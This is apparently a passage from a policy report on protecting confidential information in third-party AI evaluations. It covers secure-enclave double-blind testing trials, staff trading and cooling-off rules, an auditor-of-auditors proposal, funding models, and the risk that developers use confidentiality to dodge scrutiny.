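A secure enclave lets two organisations combine their secrets without showing them to each other. The computer's chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key that even the computer's owner can't read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an evaluator and a developer can use one:

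1. One party starts the enclave, usually on rented cloud computers. This gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. Each party checks that it matches the software it expects.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its tests. Each also submits code for the other to review. Either may black out parts of its code, if the software can confirm that those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
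4. When both approve, the enclave runs the tests, sends the results to whoever the parties have agreed on, and shuts down.

Both parties have to trust that the chip's maker and the cloud provider won't conspire against them.

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, tried this with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. The public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests, so neither risked a real secret. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The researcher running the test could see the model's whole architecture, which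 a developer would normally want to hide.

The first trial with real secrets came in August 2026. Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model it had already released, into an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with benchmark questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, drawn from a reserve that the benchmark's owner, MLCommons, had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private test of harmful content. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and that Google couldn't see their questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes this as the milestone the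 2024 trial did not reach.

The protection was incomplete. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in a form the others could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the fingerprint, so the evaluators had to place considerable trust in the company they were hiding their questions from. The model also ran on a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many. The report on the 2024 trial warns that the timing of messages between chips could reveal how a large model works.

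The encryption slows the computer by less than 5%. In both trials, the parties spent most of their effort on agreements and code review. Developing the technology has been expensive. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a grant of $10,943,400 over two years. The American standards agency, NIST, has agreed to use OpenMined's software for evaluations and to draw on the results for voluntary standards.

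An enclave does little to keep one developer's secrets from another, because AVERI's staff still read the model's answers to grade them. If AVERI tested unreleased models from Google and OpenAI this way, the same employee could know how well both models had performed and roughly when each would launch.

An enclave could reveal less. Trask and colleagues describe two millionaires who want to know which is richer without disclosing their bank balances. An enclave can compare the balances, output the answer and delete the rest. In principle, it could also run four developers' models through the same test and release only their ranking, so that nobody at the evaluator learned the scores. But a ranking doesn't show why a model failed, and a good tester often reads one answer before deciding what to try next. This method would suit a fixed set of questions much better than a search for unknown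 weaknesses.

### Trading bans, divestment and cooling-off periods

A trading ban is the least disruptive remedy because it hardly affects the tests. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, exempts index and mutual funds from its own rules. An evaluator would probably need the same exemption, since almost any pension fund may hold shares in Google's parent company. A ban can't stop an employee from tipping off a friend, as the analyst at Standard & Poor's did, and it doesn't address leaks to rival developers.

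Requiring staff to sell their shares goes further, since it also removes a reason to favour one developer in a comparison. But Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that people who leave a developer usually can't sell until some time after they leave. If evaluators turned away everyone with shares, they might lose many of the people best able to do the work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that the lead auditor own no shares directly in the company under review, while everyone else discloses theirs. That rule protects an audit of one company, but for a comparison the lead should own shares in none of the companies, because someone with OpenAI shares can gain from a harsh report on Google.

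Cooling-off periods limit what people carry to a new job. After six months, most release dates and test results would be worthless, but knowledge of architecture or training methods might not be. The delay wouldn't stop a former colleague still at the evaluator from sending newer secrets, as happened after an inspector left the American audit regulator for KPMG.

If 4 of the 20 researchers leave each year and the evaluator pays each of them to stay at home for six months, the delay costs two salaries a year, or a tenth of its research payroll. An unpaid delay would be cheaper for the evaluator, but it would discourage applicants, and California courts might well refuse to enforce it.

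Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, but admit that long ones could exclude too many people. As an alternative, someone who recently left a developer could work on an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. They recognise that the subcontractor might then run the audit while someone else leads it in name only, and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings. A narrow task also limits how many new secrets the recent employee learns, but the evaluator still has to stop her from sharing her old employer's secrets with her colleagues.

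### One evaluator for each developer

If every developer had its own evaluator, no evaluator could pass secrets between clients. But each evaluator would need its own biologists, hackers and experts on deception, and there may not be enough of them. Readers would also find it hard to tell whether a model did better because it was safer or because its test was weaker.

An evaluator with one client would also depend on that client for all its fees. Brundage and colleagues report that auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it pays more than 10% or 15% of their yearly fees. An evaluator that earned the same from every client would need at least seven to stay below 15%. Hardly any evaluator could find that many frontier developers to work for, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that evaluators could take on other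 kinds of work. Adding clients to become more independent also gives an evaluator more secrets to keep apart.

Koivula and Tlaie would reduce dependence by rotating an evaluator that works with a single company after a set period, but rotation would slowly undo the separation. If four evaluators changed places every two years, each would have worked inside all four developers after six years. Much of what they remembered would be out of date by then, but a developer might still object to admitting people who had just spent two years at its main competitor.

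### Who would inspect the evaluators?

Since a firm may not notice when its own barrier fails, someone outside the firm should check it. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American audit regulator. It would be a nonprofit so that it could pay higher salaries than the government, but the government would approve its standards. It could accredit evaluators, inspect their work, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. Several governments would share the power to appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

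A separate accreditation programme would certify that people understand AI systems, auditing and ethics, with extra certificates for specialities such as biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation through their certified staff and quality controls. People without a certificate could still do limited tasks, and university researchers could train as auditors, which would enlarge the pool of specialists. Several of the more than 40 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators. Their employers would face these inspections but would also gain business if audits became normal.

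Under the plan, evaluators face stricter requirements as their access deepens. In a "limited" audit, which might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an evaluator tests one system for a few weeks or months and relies mostly on what the company tells it. A "moderate" audit takes months, includes interviews and internal records, and might cost $1 million or more. At this level, the evaluator would need accreditation and cooling-off periods. Two deeper kinds of audit involve continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year, but neither is practical yet. Someone other than the developer would have to fund them, and the overseer would receive the evaluator's complete reports.

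That last requirement would put every developer's secrets in one more place, and PCAOB staff have leaked information before. Brundage and colleagues also suggest checking an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. This would test the first auditor's skill well, but everyone the second auditor sends would also learn the developer's secrets.

An inspector who only wanted to know whether a barrier worked would need to see far less. The plan mostly concerns the quality of audits and doesn't specify how to test a barrier, but the failures at banks and at METR suggest some checks:

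- Compare the list of people who opened a developer's files last month with the list of people assigned to that developer.
- Put a harmless marked file in one team's folder and see whether anyone on another team can open it.
- Search shared databases for misplaced confidential data.
- Interview junior staff without their managers, and ask what they have heard about other teams' projects.
- Compare calendars, to find anyone who attended confidential meetings about two developers.

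The inspector could also look for leaks that leave no record. She could ask each team to make sealed predictions about models it isn't testing, such as their release dates and scores on public tests, and open them after the launches. If the team testing OpenAI's models predicted Google's results much better than outside experts did, it had probably heard something. The evaluator would need many predictions to rule out luck, and people who knew about the check could deliberately guess badly. The check would still be one of the few ways to measure whether know-how and gossip were getting through the barrier.

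An inspected evaluator might also deserve some legal protection. Brundage and colleagues warn that a small evaluator could refuse to examine the riskiest systems because a developer unhappy with the result might sue it for far more than its fee. They propose protecting evaluators that act in good faith and follow accepted practice, which includes not misusing sensitive information. If accepted practice also included a proper barrier, this protection would give evaluators a financial reason to build one.

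### Who would pay for it?

METR is funded mainly by donations, but it refuses any from frontier developers' employees. Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market price. Donors may prefer funding research to funding compliance staff, and a developer that pays for its own audit has no reason to pay extra to protect its rivals' secrets.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund instead. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Even $10 million would cover several audits at $1 million each and leave money for a second biologist, paid leave between jobs and an inspector. The fund could also refuse to hire evaluators that lack a working barrier.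 But its managers would know when each developer had asked for a test, and could guess when each planned to release a model, so they would need rules about secrecy and trading too.

The fund would be voluntary unless governments required it. By contrast, American law makes listed companies and brokers pay for the PCAOB.

### Would stricter barriers weaken the tests?

One objection is that these rules suit large firms. An evaluator with 200 employees can afford a compliance department, while one with 30 might have to give up a researcher to hire one compliance officer. If accreditation required everything in the table above, large accounting firms might qualify first, even though they have fewer people who can find a hidden ability in a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues expect large firms to work with small specialist ones, but each subcontractor adds another organisation that has to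 keep the developers' secrets.

Regulators could instead base the rules on what an evaluator sees. An evaluator that only sends questions to a model a week before its release needs a trading ban, restricted files and little else. One that learns how four developers train their models also needs separate teams and outside inspection. American law already lets a small broker use simpler procedures than a large bank.

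The shortage of specialists is harder to solve. Training university researchers would take time, and an evaluator with one biologist can't give each of four teams its own. It could let her work with every team on biological tests only, show her nothing about architecture or release plans, and tell the developers about the arrangement. This would be an exception to the barrier, but probably better than leaving three models without a biological test. Brundage and colleagues likewise accept departures from normal practice if the evaluator justifies and discloses them.

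Brundage and colleagues also worry that fixed rules could lead evaluators to meet an audit's formal requirements without serving its purpose. An evaluator might collect signed confidentiality forms while its staff discussed every model with one another. Checks that use marked files and interviews are harder to pass with paperwork, especially if the inspector changes them from year to year.

Developers could also use confidentiality to avoid scrutiny. A developer that disliked a tough tester could say she knew too much about a competitor and ask for someone else. It could withhold records of an embarrassing incident on the grounds that the evaluator's barrier was too weak, or spend a three-week test period arguing about the terms of access. An outsider could rarely tell whether the developer's concern about confidentiality was sincere.

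A strong barrier makes these excuses less convincing, particularly if an inspector has recently approved it. Developers and evaluators could also agree, before any test begins, on standard terms that let the evaluator alone decide who does the work. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle disputes about access quickly. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, they would have the auditor draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors may when a client withholds evidence.

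While access remains voluntary, a developer can respond to a negative conclusion by not inviting the evaluator back. It might hesitate to do that if every evaluator's report had to list what the developer had withheld and the reason it gave. If a company kept citing the risk of leaks to rivals when asked about safety incidents, these reports would soon create a public record of it.
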